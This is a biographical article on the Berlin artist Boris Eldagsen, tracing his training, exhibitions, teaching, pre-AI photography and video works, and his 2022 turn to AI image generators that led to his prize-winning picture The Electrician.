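# Boris Eldagsen: his training, his photography and his move to AI-generated images

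## Studies, exhibitions, prizes and teaching up to 2022

Boris Eldagsen (born 8 May 1970 in Pirmasens, in south-west Germany) is an artist living in Berlin. He worked with photography and video for about three decades, and since 2022 he has made images with artificial intelligence. He is best known for refusing a Sony World Photography Award in April 2023 that he had won with an AI-generated image.

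He describes himself as a *photomedia* artist, by which he means that his art combines photographs, video and installation. Part of his camera work was *staged photography*, pictures of scenes arranged for the camera, often with models. In 2022 he turned to *AI image generators*, programs that make new images, usually from a written description, after training on a very large number of existing images.

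Almost everything in print about Eldagsen's career before 2022 seems to come from Eldagsen himself. He wrote the CVs and keeps the exhibition list, and many gallery and festival biographies follow his wording closely. Reviews, exhibition listings and festival announcements confirm many of the entries. Where they disagree with a biography, the biography usually has a flattering label or a wrong year, and nothing points to an invented event.

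### Studies

Alasdair Foster's interview *Boris Eldagsen* (2023), published on the website Talking Pictures, gives the fullest dates for Eldagsen's education. He studied media and drama, philosophy and German at the University of Cologne in 1991–92. He then moved to Mainz, where from 1992 to 1998 he studied philosophy at the Johannes Gutenberg University and, concurrently, visual art at the Academy of Fine Arts. During those years he also studied visual art at the Sarojini Naidu School of Arts and Communication, part of the University of Hyderabad in India, in 1994, and conceptual art at the Academy of Fine Arts in Prague in 1995. Foster had already written about Eldagsen's work for a Sydney catalogue in 2007, and the dates probably came from the artist.

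Eldagsen says on his website that he studied at the Mainz academy with Vladimir Spacek, the professor of photography, and Klaus Vogelgesang. In Prague he studied "conceptual art and intermedia" (intermedia is art that falls between the usual disciplines) with Miloš Šejn and Milan Knížák, a Czech performance artist from the Fluxus movement of the 1960s. In Hyderabad he studied with the painter and printmaker Laxma Goud. His profile on FilmFreeway, a site film-makers use to submit work to festivals, gives photography as the basis of his art from 1989, two years before he enrolled in Cologne.

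*Curriculum Vitae*, Eldagsen's seven-page CV from 2012, lists two early awards. He received a Best Student Award from the federal minister of education and science in 1996 and an award from the friends' association of Mainz University in 2001. The CV puts the years in a separate column, but they are easy to match to the awards by order. The later date is puzzling for a student prize, since Foster writes that Eldagsen's studies in Mainz ended in 1998. The association may have honoured finished work, or Eldagsen may have stayed enrolled for longer. The CV is the only source for both awards.

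### Berlin, Melbourne and the exhibition record

Eldagsen says he has lived in Berlin since 1997, which overlaps by a year with his studies in Mainz. Fellini Gallery's *boris eldagsen*, a biography from a Berlin gallery that showed him in 2014, adds that he lived between Berlin and Melbourne from 2003 to 2010. Those dates fit well with his teaching in Melbourne from 2004 to 2010 and his Australian solo shows from 2005 to 2009.

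His later biographies begin the exhibition history in 2000, but the 2012 CV also lists catalogues from 1998 for the Videonale in Bonn and a Hamburg short film festival. His first listed solo show in Australia was "Go For Gold" in 2005, at the gallery of the Victorian College of the Arts in Melbourne. In 2007 the Australian Centre for Photography in Sydney showed "No Cure", a video and sound installation. photography-now's *NoCure*, an exhibition listing, confirms the show and dates it from 23 August to 29 September. A review in the arts magazine RealTime, *aglow in the dark* by Gallasch (2007), also confirms it. The review discusses Eldagsen beside two other artists in "New German Photomedia", a programme in a festival that the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute, held in Australia.

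The Sydney centre had already used "photomedia" in the subtitle of a 2006 exhibition, and a Melbourne college where Eldagsen taught offered it as a subject. He may well have picked up the word there.

Eldagsen's exhibition labels can be misleading. His 2012 CV lists the 2006 exhibition "If you leave me can I come too" as a solo exhibition, but photography-now's listing for *If You Leave Me, can I Come Too?* names nine artists or groups. One of them is BORIS+NATASCHA, his duo with the artist Natascha Stellmach. Four of the ten "selected" solo exhibitions in the CV belong to the duo, and at least this one was a group show. Foster's count of nine solo exhibitions by 2023 does not match the CV either, and his figure of twenty-one group shows is far too low, because Eldagsen's own list has more entries than that for a single year.

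The most notable early entry in Germany is the 2007 Körber Foto-Award, a photography prize from a Hamburg foundation. Eldagsen marks it "selection", so the jury chose his work for the exhibition at the Deichtorhallen, a large Hamburg art venue, but he does not claim to have won. Only the 2012 CV includes the entry, though it also lists an accompanying catalogue. The Pirmasens municipal museums gave him a solo show in 2009, and in 2010 he took part in the Kaiserslautern exhibition for the Pfalzpreis, a regional art prize.

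The short biographies of Eldagsen that galleries reprint consist largely of institutions' names, which mean only that each place once showed something by him. "Fridericianum Kassel" refers to a 2008 presentation by the duo, "Bundeskunsthalle Bonn" to one day in August 2016, and "Moscow Museum of Modern Art" to a 2011 group show called "Expanded Cinema". The entries are accurate, and many artists write their CVs the same way.

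Of Eldagsen's exhibition credits, Venice looks the most overstated. The introduction to his 2012 CV puts "Venice Biennale" first among the places that had shown his work, but the entry further down is for the "2nd Internet Pavilion for the Venice Biennale", an event of June 2011. The artist Miltos Manetas had founded this pavilion in 2009. For its second edition he used the Bring Your Own Beamer format, in which artists bring their own projectors and show work on any surface they can find. The organisers' page, Internet Pavilion, lists about fifty participants, including a "Boris Eldagser". Rhizome (2011), an organisation for digital art, reported from the evening on San Servolo, an island fifteen minutes by boat from the centre of Venice. It called only the 2009 pavilion an "official" side project of the Biennale.

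Eldagsen showed work in Venice in an open-format event alongside the Biennale. His later biographies drop the Biennale's name, and he keeps the accurate wording in *Exhibitions*, the dated list on his website.

That list also shows how busy he was, although it includes one-night screenings, which raise the totals. It has 14 entries for 2013, 18 for 2014, 26 for 2015 and 20 for 2016, then five to seven a year until 2019, one in 2020, six in 2021 and four in 2022. Part of the drop may come from a change in what he recorded, and 2020 was a bad year for exhibitions generally. The later entries still include large festivals, such as Chobi Mela in Dhaka (2017), the Kochi-Muziris Biennale in India (2018–19) and the DongGang festival in South Korea (2021).

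### Prizes and the DFA

Eldagsen's busy years followed his best-known prize as a photographer, the Prix Voies Off. Voies Off is a festival in Arles, in the south of France, that runs alongside the larger Rencontres d'Arles. In July, Eldagsen (2013) announced that he had won the prize for *how to disappear completely / THE POEMS*. The five jurors he listed included the festival's artistic director, Christophe Laloi.

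Foster dates the same prize to 2014, as does the identical biography in Michael Dooney's notes to a podcast recorded in July 2023. The announcement from the time shows that the prize was awarded in 2013. The Dutch photography organisation Noorderlicht also gives 2013, although its *Boris Eldagsen* credits the prize to the Rencontres. The later date may come from the solo show that Eldagsen opened at the festival's gallery in December 2014.

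In 2015 the same work won an award at FORMAT, a biennial photography festival in Derby, England. a-n (2015), a British artists' organisation, reported ten award recipients, with 76 projects in the exhibition. Eldagsen and the photographer Fan Shi San both received The Photography Show Award. Eldagsen's *THE POEMS receive FORMAT EXPOSURE Award* gives the same list of winners. Foster calls the prize "best show". The Photography Show is a British trade fair, and several of the other awards also carried company names, so Foster probably mistook a sponsor's name for a judgement of the work.

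The 2012 CV includes a few earlier prizes for film and media art. In 2008 the duo won the Prix Partouche for experimental short film at the Le Havre biennial. Eldagsen also lists a net art competition in Bourges and a media forum in Moscow, both from 2009, under "awards and grants" without saying what he received.

Eldagsen has belonged to the Deutsche Fotografische Akademie (DFA), a German association of photographers, since 2014. In *Deutsche Fotografische Akademie*, a post about joining, he explains that the DFA admits members by invitation only and has its roots in a society founded in 1919. His membership was therefore recognition from other photographers, and it came soon after Arles. The Goethe-Institut's *Social Media* page, a workshop announcement, mentions the membership in the same sentence as two events of 2013, as if it also dated from that year. An invitation in 2013 and admission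 in 2014 would explain the difference.

### Teaching

Eldagsen began to teach in 2004. Eldagsen, in *Academic CV*, attaches a year to each course up to 2019, which also makes it the best key to the loose dates in the 2012 document. The main strands were these:

| Years | Place | Courses |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | Academy of Fine Arts, Mainz | Guest professorship in photography; first-year tutorials |
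| 2004–07 | Centre for Ideas, Victorian College of the Arts, Melbourne | "Good & Evil as presented by Media, Arts & Philosophy"; "Simulation"; "The Happiness Show"; "No One Here Gets Out Alive?" |
| 2007–14 | Workshops in Melbourne, Edinburgh, Frankfurt, Vienna and Leipzig | "No-Budget Staged Photography" |
| 2008 and 2010 | Photography Studies College, Melbourne | Guest professorships in art photography and photomedia; "An Accelerated Course in Reality"; "Lose Yourself" |
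| 2012–16 | Furtwangen University, faculty of digital media | "Creativity in Branding" |
| 2014–19 | Workshops in Berlin, Singapore, Dhaka and Bahrain | "Hijacking Reality"; "Pimp Up Your Posts" |

Eldagsen's early Melbourne seminars, which deal with evil, happiness and simulation, seem to reflect his philosophy education. Of the courses he gave at the Centre for Ideas, only "Innovation & Inspiration", a training session for teachers, has a practical-sounding title. "Lose Yourself" is close to his own art, which he described in the 2012 CV as revolving around "losing oneself". He also gave the DFA a lecture called "How to disappear completely" before he was a member and before his work of the same name won in Arles.

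By 2016 Eldagsen's lectures had turned to the unconscious, which he spoke about at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore that year and at Jadavpur University in Kolkata in 2017. He also gave a lecture series in Dhaka in 2017, with the titles "What is Creativity?", "What is Reality?", "What is the Mind?" and "What is Art?".

The workshops were more practical. "No-Budget Staged Photography" and "Directing Models and Amateurs", the latter taught at RMIT University in Melbourne in 2010, suggest that Eldagsen staged his pictures cheaply and expected students to do the same. He also taught the production of ideas as a craft. *360° Creativity* sets out a course on creative types and theories, the role of the unconscious, strategies, techniques and ways past artist's block. The titles can't show what happened in the workshops, but the same few concerns recur in them over fifteen years.

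The two CVs give different titles for some courses. The 2012 Furtwangen course is "Brand upon the Brain" in the older CV and "Creativity in Branding" in the later one. The Mainz tutorials are "Inszenierte Kunst" (staged art) in one and "Orientierungsklasse" (a foundation class) in the other. In each case, the two titles are probably a working title and an official one for the same course.

Eldagsen certainly taught at these schools. His *Academic References* reprints testimonials signed by named heads and professors at Furtwangen, Mainz and several Melbourne institutions. Spacek, his old teacher, wrote the one from Mainz. He says the whole class had developed well "upon my return", so Eldagsen seems to have stood in for him. Naomi Cass, director of the Centre for Contemporary Photography in Melbourne, says the centre repeated his programme because students asked for it. The praise itself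 is weak evidence, because some of the testimonials are job references and Eldagsen chose which ones to publish.

### Agencies, car brands and Roger Ballen

The branding course drew on a second career. Eldagsen has worked since 2001 as a freelance strategist and idea generator for advertising and digital agencies, according to Medientage München's *Boris Eldagsen*, a speaker profile from a media conference. The agencies listed include R/GA, Razorfish, Saatchi & Saatchi and Scholz & Friends. The Goethe-Institut adds that he produced worldwide social media guidelines for the car maker Audi and managed digital campaigns for BMW and its Mini brand. Neither profile gives dates for the car work, and both are presumably based on a text he supplied.

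By the time image generators arrived, Eldagsen had worked in digital marketing for two decades and was already teaching artists how to improve their social media posts. His 2012 CV, which he wrote for the art world, leaves out the marketing work. Anyone who read only his exhibition record would take him for a full-time artist and lecturer.

Eldagsen combined his two careers in his work for other photographers. By August 2022 he was the DFA member responsible for everything digital, according to a ProfiFoto magazine interview quoted on the *Boris Eldagsen* page of his Berlin gallery, Photo Edition Berlin. He had also been a digital consultant since 2019 to Roger Ballen, an American-born photographer in Johannesburg known for dark, staged, mostly black-and-white pictures. Foster and Eldagsen's own short biography from 2023, *Boris Eldagsen*, both give that starting year.

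Eldagsen and Ballen had met by 2013, when Eldagsen attended a masterclass that Ballen gave, and Photo Edition Berlin describes a lively exchange between them ever since. There is no record of what Ballen paid him to do beyond the job title. In *ARLES*, a post on an installation he showed in 2021 with the Bangladeshi artist Tanvir Taolad, Eldagsen quotes Ballen calling their images "truly unique, unforgettable, and above all powerful". Ballen may have been sincere, as his interest in the unconscious is close to Eldagsen's own, but his praise is not independent, because Eldagsen had been working for him for about two years by then.

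## The photographs, videos and installations he made before AI

By the 2010s Eldagsen was presenting nearly all of his camera work as an inquiry into the unconscious. His earlier pieces are easier to describe than the night photographs that won him prizes in Arles and Derby. They include a room of pensioners performing rock lyrics and a set of music videos made from junk email.

### No Cure

*No Cure* (2006) is a video installation on four huge screens that surround the viewer in a darkened room. Each screen shows an elderly German in a white hospital gown, their deeply lined face tinged blue. The four take turns delivering the lyrics of "Cold", "One Hundred Years" and "Sinking", three bleak songs by the English band The Cure. On his page about the work, *THE SCHOOL OF TIME*, Eldagsen calls it a "hospital karaoke installation" and gives the performers' age as 80. The Melbourne composer David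 Chisholm built the electronic score from themes in Wagner's opera *Götterdämmerung* (Twilight of the Gods). The piece lasts about fourteen minutes and loops.

The words appear on a screen, as in karaoke, but each speaker's subtitles run across the face opposite. Julia Kvasok, a critic who saw the work in Moscow in 2011, wrote that visitors have to turn their backs on the old woman to read her words across an old man's tense face. In her review, which Eldagsen quotes in *MOSCOW*, she said they are soon rotating in the middle of the room.

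Gallasch heard the four voices in Sydney in 2007 and described them as reciting, whereas Eldagsen describes them as singing. They sounded sad, anxious and sometimes angry to Gallasch, as if the four were addressing the visitor or each other. He considered the work both portraiture, because the four were still, and drama, because they spoke. His description is more informative than Eldagsen's own line about "the transience of life and memory", which an Athens festival reprinted almost unchanged. The same phrase appears in a notice from the website artdaily that Eldagsen quotes as press praise, so he may be quoting his own publicity.

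He also altered Gallasch's review. In the original closing passage, Gallasch attributes a "mutual, unearthly, transforming radiance" to Eldagsen and the photographer Thomas Weinberger, contrasts it with the dark room that Natascha Stellmach built, and says that "all three collectively" conjure other states of being. The version on Eldagsen's page omits the names and the contrast without marking the cuts, so praise for the whole exhibition appears to be praise for *No Cure*. The word "mutual" is the only remaining sign that the praise was shared. Gallasch did admire the piece, and the Sydney Morning Herald seems to have called it a festival highlight, so Eldagsen gained little from the edit.

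### BORIS+NATASCHA

Stellmach, the other half of the duo BORIS+NATASCHA, showed her own installation in Sydney, *The Book of Back*. Visitors climbed through an old white wardrobe into a bedroom. The skins of frogs killed on the road hung on the wall, near a doll in a kangaroo suit with "Nazi Girl" on its T-shirt, and a television under the bed showed a fowl being slaughtered. Stellmach, who was born in Germany and lived in Australia, mixed her family's history with fantasy in a book that lay on a tree stump. Gallasch contrasted the raw physicality of her objects with the glow of Eldagsen's screens.

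The works the two made together are much harder to picture because Photo Edition Berlin lists them without descriptions. The gallery credits the duo with "Fantômes & Cauchemars" (ghosts and nightmares) in Beauvais and "Oracle Nite" in Vienna, both in 2011, and with a Berlin exhibition in 2014. The titles suggest a taste for the uncanny. In *SPAM the musical*, a competition entry from 2010–11, Eldagsen names a New York gallery that represented him only for the joint work.

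### SPAM the musical

The largest of Eldagsen's collaborations began without any artists' names. New Media Scotland, a public agency for art that uses technology, premiered *SPAM the musical* at the Edinburgh Art Festival on 28 August 2008, with "guerilla screenings" at places it did not announce. Rhizome's *SPAM the Musical* (2008), the agency's press release, describes three videos based on two years' collection of spam emails. Each opens as light entertainment and then cuts to a grim "deleted scene":

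- *The Lonely Girls* takes three emails from women supposedly looking for a boyfriend and turns them into a teenage sleepover, with the girls competing for the viewer's attention. In the deleted scene a woman hangs like a puppet while anonymous male hands force her to sing a warped rock song.
- *The Lottery* is a game show with a manic host and an assistant who screams out the winning numbers. Afterwards, voices in the head tell the viewer that he is a loser.
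- *The Dying Woman* sets to music an email from a woman of 59 who says she has cancer and will hand over her fortune in return for bank details. She sings a camp opera aria among chandeliers and plastic crabs, and then lies in a harshly lit hospital bed to the sound of machines.

In his competition entry, Eldagsen compared the two parts to a warm and a cold shower. He called the warm part, which gets people to share the video, a Trojan horse for the cold part, which shows them reality. At least two critics seem to have noticed the contrast. In notices included in Eldagsen's *THE SCHOOL OF SPAM*, RealTime found the work "very funny" and "very disturbing", and the Berliner Zeitung said that the deleted scenes were touching. But the notice he credits to the Edinburgh festival consists of two sentences from the project's own press release.

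The publicity plan imitated spam too. The makers would upload the videos to more than a hundred platforms, take addresses from art newsletters, and ask every viewer to forward the clips to journalists, curators and museums. Their stated aim was to get the attention of curators and museum directors and so challenge "the international art circus". In the release, they credited 16 anonymous artists, asked editors not to print the artists' names, and offered a spokesperson who would give interviews and pose for photographs incognito.

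Eldagsen was almost certainly the unnamed artist who led a workshop in Edinburgh two days after the premiere. New Media Scotland's *Tagged With_SPAM* advertised the artist as one of the makers, with 15 years of experience in "no-budget staged photography", a phrase that matches the title of Eldagsen's own workshops.

The project was first presented as the work of 16 anonymous artists, but Eldagsen was soon named as its author. When it went to the Videomedeja festival in Serbia in 2009, the festival's entry for *SPAM the musical (THE LONELY GIRLS)* put his name at the top, with "nearly a dozen Melbourne artists" in support. The Romanian festival Simultan named him as the author of the same video, above the old text about 16 anonymous artists. The larger number may have been part of the joke, or it may have included people outside Melbourne.

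By 2008 Eldagsen already treated publicity as material for art. He knew the trade from his agency work, and he told the VideoChannel Interview Project that social media jobs helped to pay for his films. He seems to have used anonymity to attract attention, and he gave it up once festivals wanted an author. New Media Scotland knew the secret and told editors that there was one, so the anonymity should not be seen as a rehearsal for 2023. It is also unclear how well the spamming worked. Eldagsen says the videos had over 60 showings and lists 43, but most were at video and media art festivals, where work like this would normally be shown anyway.

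### THE POEMS

In 2010 Eldagsen changed how he worked. He told Simon Hall in *BUENOS AIRES* (2015), an interview for the website of the Photographic Museum of Humanity, that his teachers had imposed on him the habit of working in series, and that he finally got rid of it after twenty years. He also dropped every part of production that annoyed him. The result was a large stock of single images that he could combine differently for each exhibition. In *THE POEMS*, Eldagsen gives the total as 115 photographs and 10 videos, made between 2010 and 2017. The dates and the count are uncertain, though. His profile at the Photographic Museum of Humanity starts the work in 2009 and includes a *POEM #122*, and Noorderlicht starts it in 2008. He probably included some older pictures and later dropped others.

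Most of the pictures have numbers instead of titles. Eldagsen calls them poems because he wants viewers to complete them from their own feelings and memories, and he thinks descriptive titles encourage people to reason about a picture before they feel anything.

The photographs are night scenes. The Berlin gallery Fenster61 described them as full of riddles, reflections and shadows. In *BERLIN* (2015), an essay for the art platform ArtConnect, Anna Martini could not tell foreground from background, or the real from the fictional. The Dutch magazine GUP, which Eldagsen quotes in *AMSTERDAM*, compared the experience to walking onto a David Lynch film set. Readers of the online magazine Burn mentioned orange tones and whites so overexposed that they had lost all detail. One picture reminded a reader of Gregory Crewdson, an American photographer who stages elaborate scenes that look like film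 stills.

Eldagsen photographs only after sunset, "so that all the unwanted details are left out", as he told Martini. He composes by intuition and then removes whatever the picture doesn't need, much of which the darkness already hides. His equipment is minimal. Gerasimenko, in *MOSCOW*, an interview for a Russian magazine, reports a camera that cost €50. Eldagsen also works "in-camera", creating the effect through light, framing and exposure as he takes the picture, and rules out digital manipulation afterwards.

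From there he makes pictures in two ways. In the first, which he calls *Inverted Street Photography*, Eldagsen roams the streets "like a moth" looking for light. He looks for things he can photograph so that the place stops mattering and the thing becomes a symbol for a state of mind, whereas an ordinary street photographer wants to show something about a place, a person or an event.

The second way is to stage a scene with a model, usually someone who knows his work and wants to take part. They first "map" where their unconscious minds overlap. He develops ideas from that overlap, then follows new ones that come up during the shoot. He doesn't explain how the mapping works, but it is presumably a conversation about memories, fears and associations.

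Eldagsen mixes the two kinds of picture without labels. He told Hall that many reviewers had advised him to show only one kind, but when he asked them to pick out the staged images, "all of them failed". He doesn't say how many reviewers there were or which pictures he showed them, though Martini's confusion makes the story believable. The claim about digital manipulation depends more on his word, because the galleries and magazines that repeat it mostly use his phrasing. The burnt-out whites are consistent with pictures made without digital manipulation, but they don't prove it.

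### LIMBOS and THE SCHOOLS

Eldagsen was as tired of conventional hanging as he was of series. Ten pictures of the same size in a line "bored me to death", he told Sharon Boothroyd in a 2015 interview. In response, he developed the *LIMBO*, which combines wallpaper, objects, photographs and video to fit a particular room. He plans it from a map and photographs of the space, and ideally a short phone video.

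In a typical installation, photographs in five sizes hang in clusters on large printed wallpaper, and videos play on the wallpaper, either directly or reflected by mirrors. The changes of scale keep visitors moving and make them feel like giants over a tiny print, then like small figures inside a picture. At the 2015 Noorderlicht festival in Groningen, the installation was eleven metres wide and three high. Le Petit Espace, which showed THE POEMS in Paris that year, told L'Oeil de la Photographie in *PARIS* that wallpaper gives buyers a monumental work at a modest price.

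Fellini Gallery divides Eldagsen's videos into "video poems", which extend the photographs, and *THE SCHOOLS*, conceptual pieces about the urge to lose oneself. He finds this urge in religion and mysticism as well as in drugs, sex, hypnosis, mass events and extreme sports. He cites Aldous Huxley on the desire to escape and Georges Bataille on transgression.

Two of these pieces fit the idea closely. *SUPERHIGH* (2013) is a 38-minute mock casting show that Eldagsen and Taeubner made with support from an online arm of the broadcaster Arte. Six candidates demonstrate ways of getting high without drugs to a jury that is on drugs. In *THE SCHOOL OF CYBERSEX*, Eldagsen describes a much more uncomfortable video from 2012, which uses webcam footage of people he had online sex with between 2000 and 2003. He calls it an unflattering portrait of himself.

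Eldagsen later added other works to the group, renaming *No Cure* as *THE SCHOOL OF TIME* and *SPAM the musical* as *THE SCHOOL OF SPAM*. The new label suits *SPAM the musical* quite well, since spam works on people who want to believe in love or money. It suits *No Cure* less well, because the four old people in it seem to be losing their lives and memories against their will.

### The unconscious and the critics

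Eldagsen explains this work through two ideas associated with the psychologist Carl Jung, that people share a *collective unconscious* and that it holds *archetypes*, basic images and figures that recur across cultures. He argues that some pictures can reach the collective unconscious and "trigger emotions and unlock memories" that reason cannot access.

Critics confirm part of this. Anna Gripp of the Hamburg magazine Photonews, whom Eldagsen quotes in *VIENNA & MODENA & HAMBURG*, gave him a "singular position" in current photography and liked that he allowed feeling where others would fear kitsch. The Austrian magazine Eikon, reporting on the Arles prize, attributed the work's appeal to its play with light, its staging and its mysticism. Viewers clearly found the pictures strange and moving, but they often compared them to the work of film-makers and other photographers, which suggests that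 some of the effect comes from cinema. The reviews don't show that people from different cultures respond to the same archetypes, and it's hard to see how an exhibition could show this.

The least flattering response came from readers of Burn, which published *The Poems* (2014) with a statement about "the limits of what can be depicted". Nearly all who commented praised the photographs, but several wished the text had been left out. One called the introduction "utter nonsense", and two complained of "art blah". Eldagsen says he wants people to look first and distrust explanations, and these readers did much the same.

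He also says that in thirty years of photographing he "never documented what was in front of my lens". He told Foster this in 2023, when it made the step to AI look natural, but he had told Hall and Gerasimenko much the same years before. His philosophical argument for the claim is weak. He told Hall that there are over a dozen theories of reality, all resting on unproven assumptions, so a camera can't establish the truth. But a photograph still records that a particular man stood under a particular lamp, even if philosophers disagree about reality in general. The claim is more convincing as a description of his practice, at least for THE POEMS, whose reviewers rarely mention a place or an event. It is less true of the videos, since Gallasch saw portraits in *No Cure* and the cybersex piece consists of recordings of real encounters.

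## How he came to AI image generators in 2022

Eldagsen began using AI image generators in the summer of 2022. In ProfiFoto's *Interview on Machine Learning Imagery*, dated 22 August 2022, he said he had started because he wanted more pictures for a project about the Second World War. He has added other reasons since, mostly after he won the Sony prize in March 2023 and interviewers began asking how he had started.

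### TRAUMA PORN

The project was *TRAUMA PORN*, an installation he makes with Tanvir Taolad. It starts from private photographs that German soldiers and civilians took in the 1930s and 1940s. Eldagsen found some of them in a box his father had left and bought others at flea markets and on eBay. The art historian Petra Bopp lists the motifs in *Introduction to the installation "Trauma Porn"* (2023), a talk at the Augsburg showing. Soldiers pose with their equipment, drive pigs and cows off Soviet farms, and act out killings for fun. The photographs also show burning houses and hanged bodies.

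In *TRAUMA PORN*, Eldagsen and Taolad (2023) say they want to recreate the flashbacks of Eldagsen's father, who went to war as a teenager, and to enter the mind of an average person who went along with the regime. Taolad joined to balance Eldagsen's bias. Bopp connects Taolad's side of the work with the 1971 war in Bangladesh.

Eldagsen and Taolad have worked together since 2017. Eldagsen told Foster in April 2023 that they no longer take photographs for their joint work. Instead, they take apart and reassemble material from their archives, mostly by analogue means. Taolad sends five or ten variations of a motif, and Eldagsen chooses the best and continues from there. According to Bopp, Taolad roughens and fogs the surface of a print with acid, rearranges and colours the picture, and photographs the result.

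An image generator usually produces four versions of a picture from a *prompt*, the text that describes it. The user picks one and keeps working with it. Eldagsen said that this "corresponds exactly" to his exchange with Taolad, so the workflow was not new to him. The comparison describes the procedure fairly, since in both cases he selects from options he did not make. But Taolad decides which variations are worth sending, while a generator's four versions differ by chance. Eldagsen may have noticed the similarity only later, since he mentioned the four versions to ProfiFoto in August 2022 without mentioning Taolad's variations. In that interview he compared prompting to sculpture, because each round chisels the image a little finer.

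TRAUMA PORN, first shown in Kaunas, Lithuania, in October 2023, did include generated pictures. The original photographs hang behind glass in small wooden frames. The pictures that the two artists altered by collage, chemicals and AI appear as wallpaper or in box frames. Eldagsen and an assistant, the Spanish photographer Carlos Collado, also used the old photographs to generate new pictures in the same style, which they glued straight onto the wall. The different mounts let visitors tell the groups apart, whereas Eldagsen had never given viewers of THE POEMS such help. The Phoblographer (2024), a photography website, counts TRAUMA PORN among the best-received works of his career.

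### The inward journey and the lost jobs

In the August interview Eldagsen also said that most photographers react to a world in front of the lens, whereas with AI they have to draw the content from themselves. He had made that change in his art long before, so for him AI was an enrichment. This explanation dates from the same time as the one about TRAUMA PORN, and it agrees with what he had been saying for years about his camera work.

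By the spring of 2023 he had added a good deal of theory to it. He told Foster that AI had "internalised our primordial ideas", and he made the same point to Bisson in *Boris Eldagsen. Augmented Intelligence*, naming Plato and Jung. This is hard to accept as an account of how the programs work. They learned from an enormous number of captioned pictures, largely from the internet, which record what people photograph, sell and post. Archetypes aren't needed to explain how a model can pick up the conventions those pictures share, such as the look of a 1940s portrait.

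Eldagsen also told Bisson about a different starting point. In 2018 he met Brazilian performance artists who built themselves new bodies and organs from latex and prostheses. He found that they often did this to leave a traumatic experience behind. He made videos with them and came to AI about three years later. He doesn't mention the performers in his 2022 interviews, but the interest in altered bodies carried over into his AI work. One picture from *VOMIT*, an early AI series, shows a man with bones for arms.

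In Falmouth University's *Boris Eldagsen on AI generated images* (2023), a July interview, Eldagsen gives everyday reasons for taking up AI image generators. The French photographer David Fathi, who had been experimenting for six months, got him hooked. Eldagsen's commercial jobs had disappeared after the pandemic, he felt too old for advertising, and he said his art career "has not really taken off". For private reasons he could not go out to photograph in the autumn of 2022, so he generated images on his phone. In January 2023 he decided to work on AI full-time.

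This account is easy to believe because he had little to gain from telling an interviewer that his career had stalled. It is also compatible with the artistic reasons. TRAUMA PORN explains why he tried the programs that summer, but the lack of other work explains much better why they became his job.

He still did some photography. In *The future of photography is defined by AI image generators*, an early 2023 interview with the magazine digit!, he says he regularly takes pictures at night on Berlin's Museum Island, always in the same place.

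### Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

Eldagsen has named two different programs as his first AI image generator. In November 2022 he told Kühle (*Interview on AI in Photography*, 2022) that he had started with Midjourney, found it too much like illustration, and switched to DALL-E 2 as a beta tester. A few months later he told digit! that he had started with DALL-E 2 and "now" also used Midjourney.

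The November version is probably right, because it is the earlier of the two and gives a reason for the switch. He had also told ProfiFoto that he waited six weeks for access to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which left him plenty of time to try something else. By July 2023 he was saying that the wait had been a week. If he had already waited six weeks and used the program by 22 August, he must have registered by about 11 July. Perhaps he called DALL-E 2 his first because it was the first he used seriously.

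He lost his DALL-E 2 account that summer after about 50 warnings for testing its content rules, and later continued with a new account.

Stable Diffusion came out as open-source software at the end of August. Eldagsen had already tried DreamStudio, a paid service built on it. Running the free version on his own computer was much harder. He told Kühle that the installation alone made him feel he had to be a programmer, and he had to watch two videos to find his way around. But the free version gave him far more control, and he could train it with his own material.

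He used that freedom to invent words and to nest sentences until it was unclear which noun was the subject and which the object, just to see what came out. Once ChatGPT was available, he had it write about a non-existent art movement called "Neuroplastic Expressionism". Then he cut the text down to a few striking phrases and fed them to DALL-E 2. He told digit! that he had no idea how else he could have made the resulting images.

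The pictures from these months are mostly grotesque. They reminded the interviewer for digit! of Hieronymus Bosch and David Lynch's film *Eraserhead*. A Dutch magazine had also compared THE POEMS to Lynch, so his taste did not change much when he switched tools.

### How the generators make a picture

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion are *diffusion models*. To train one, engineers take captioned pictures and add random noise to them in varying amounts, from a light grain to complete static. In the usual formula, the noisy picture is √a times the original plus √(1 − a) times the noise, where a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. A neural network estimates the noise from the noisy picture and the caption. The training program compares this estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the network to reduce the error. After a very large number of examples, the network can estimate the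 noise in pictures that were not in its training data.

To make a new image, the program starts with only random noise. The network uses the prompt to estimate which part of it is noise, and the program removes a little of that noise. It repeats these steps, often several dozen times, until a picture is left. Popular Science's *DALL-E's latest trick* describes this as editing noise to match the prompt as closely as possible.

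The settings that Eldagsen showed Kühle included the "sampling steps", which are the rounds of noise removal, and the "seed", a number that fixes the starting noise. Another user with the same seed, prompt and settings can get the same picture, while changing the seed produces different versions of one prompt. He could also name things to leave out. When he asked for a bear eating pizza in a 1980s Polaroid, the program put a kitchen behind it, which he could remove by entering "kitchen" as a negative.

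Eldagsen's explanation to digit! was slightly wrong. He said the AI first dissolves a suitable training image into white noise and then builds a new image from it. Images are dissolved into noise during training, and the program does not look up a training image when someone types a prompt. He explained it better to Foster in April 2023, saying that the result is "not a collage of fragments" from a database.

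Two editing techniques matter for his work. In *inpainting*, the user erases part of an image and the generator fills the gap according to a new prompt. In Scientific American's *How This AI Image Won a Major Photography Competition*, Eldagsen gives the example of erasing a man's tie, asking for a white one, and trying again if he dislikes the suggestions. *Outpainting* fills in the area beyond the picture's edges in the same way, adding the man's trousers, a chair and a floor. OpenAI's *DALL·E* announcement says that outpainting takes account of the image's existing shadows, reflections and textures, which helps the new part match the old.

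### The Electrician

*The Electrician*, which won the Sony prize, is a black-and-white picture of two women, the older one hiding behind the younger, with a man's hand reaching in from outside the frame. It belongs to the series *PSEUDOMNESIA*, a word for a false memory. Eldagsen (2022) calls its images fake memories of a past "that never existed, that no-one photographed".

The 1940s look came from the old photographs he had been collecting. He told Scientific American that his first experiment was to see whether AI could recreate images of that time. *AI-generated images are not photography* (Baki, 2025) reports the same explanation from him, with TRAUMA PORN named as the reason. On this point, his later recollection agrees with what he said in August 2022. But he made *The Electrician* using only text prompts, inpainting and outpainting, so the women in it are not altered versions of people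 in his collection.

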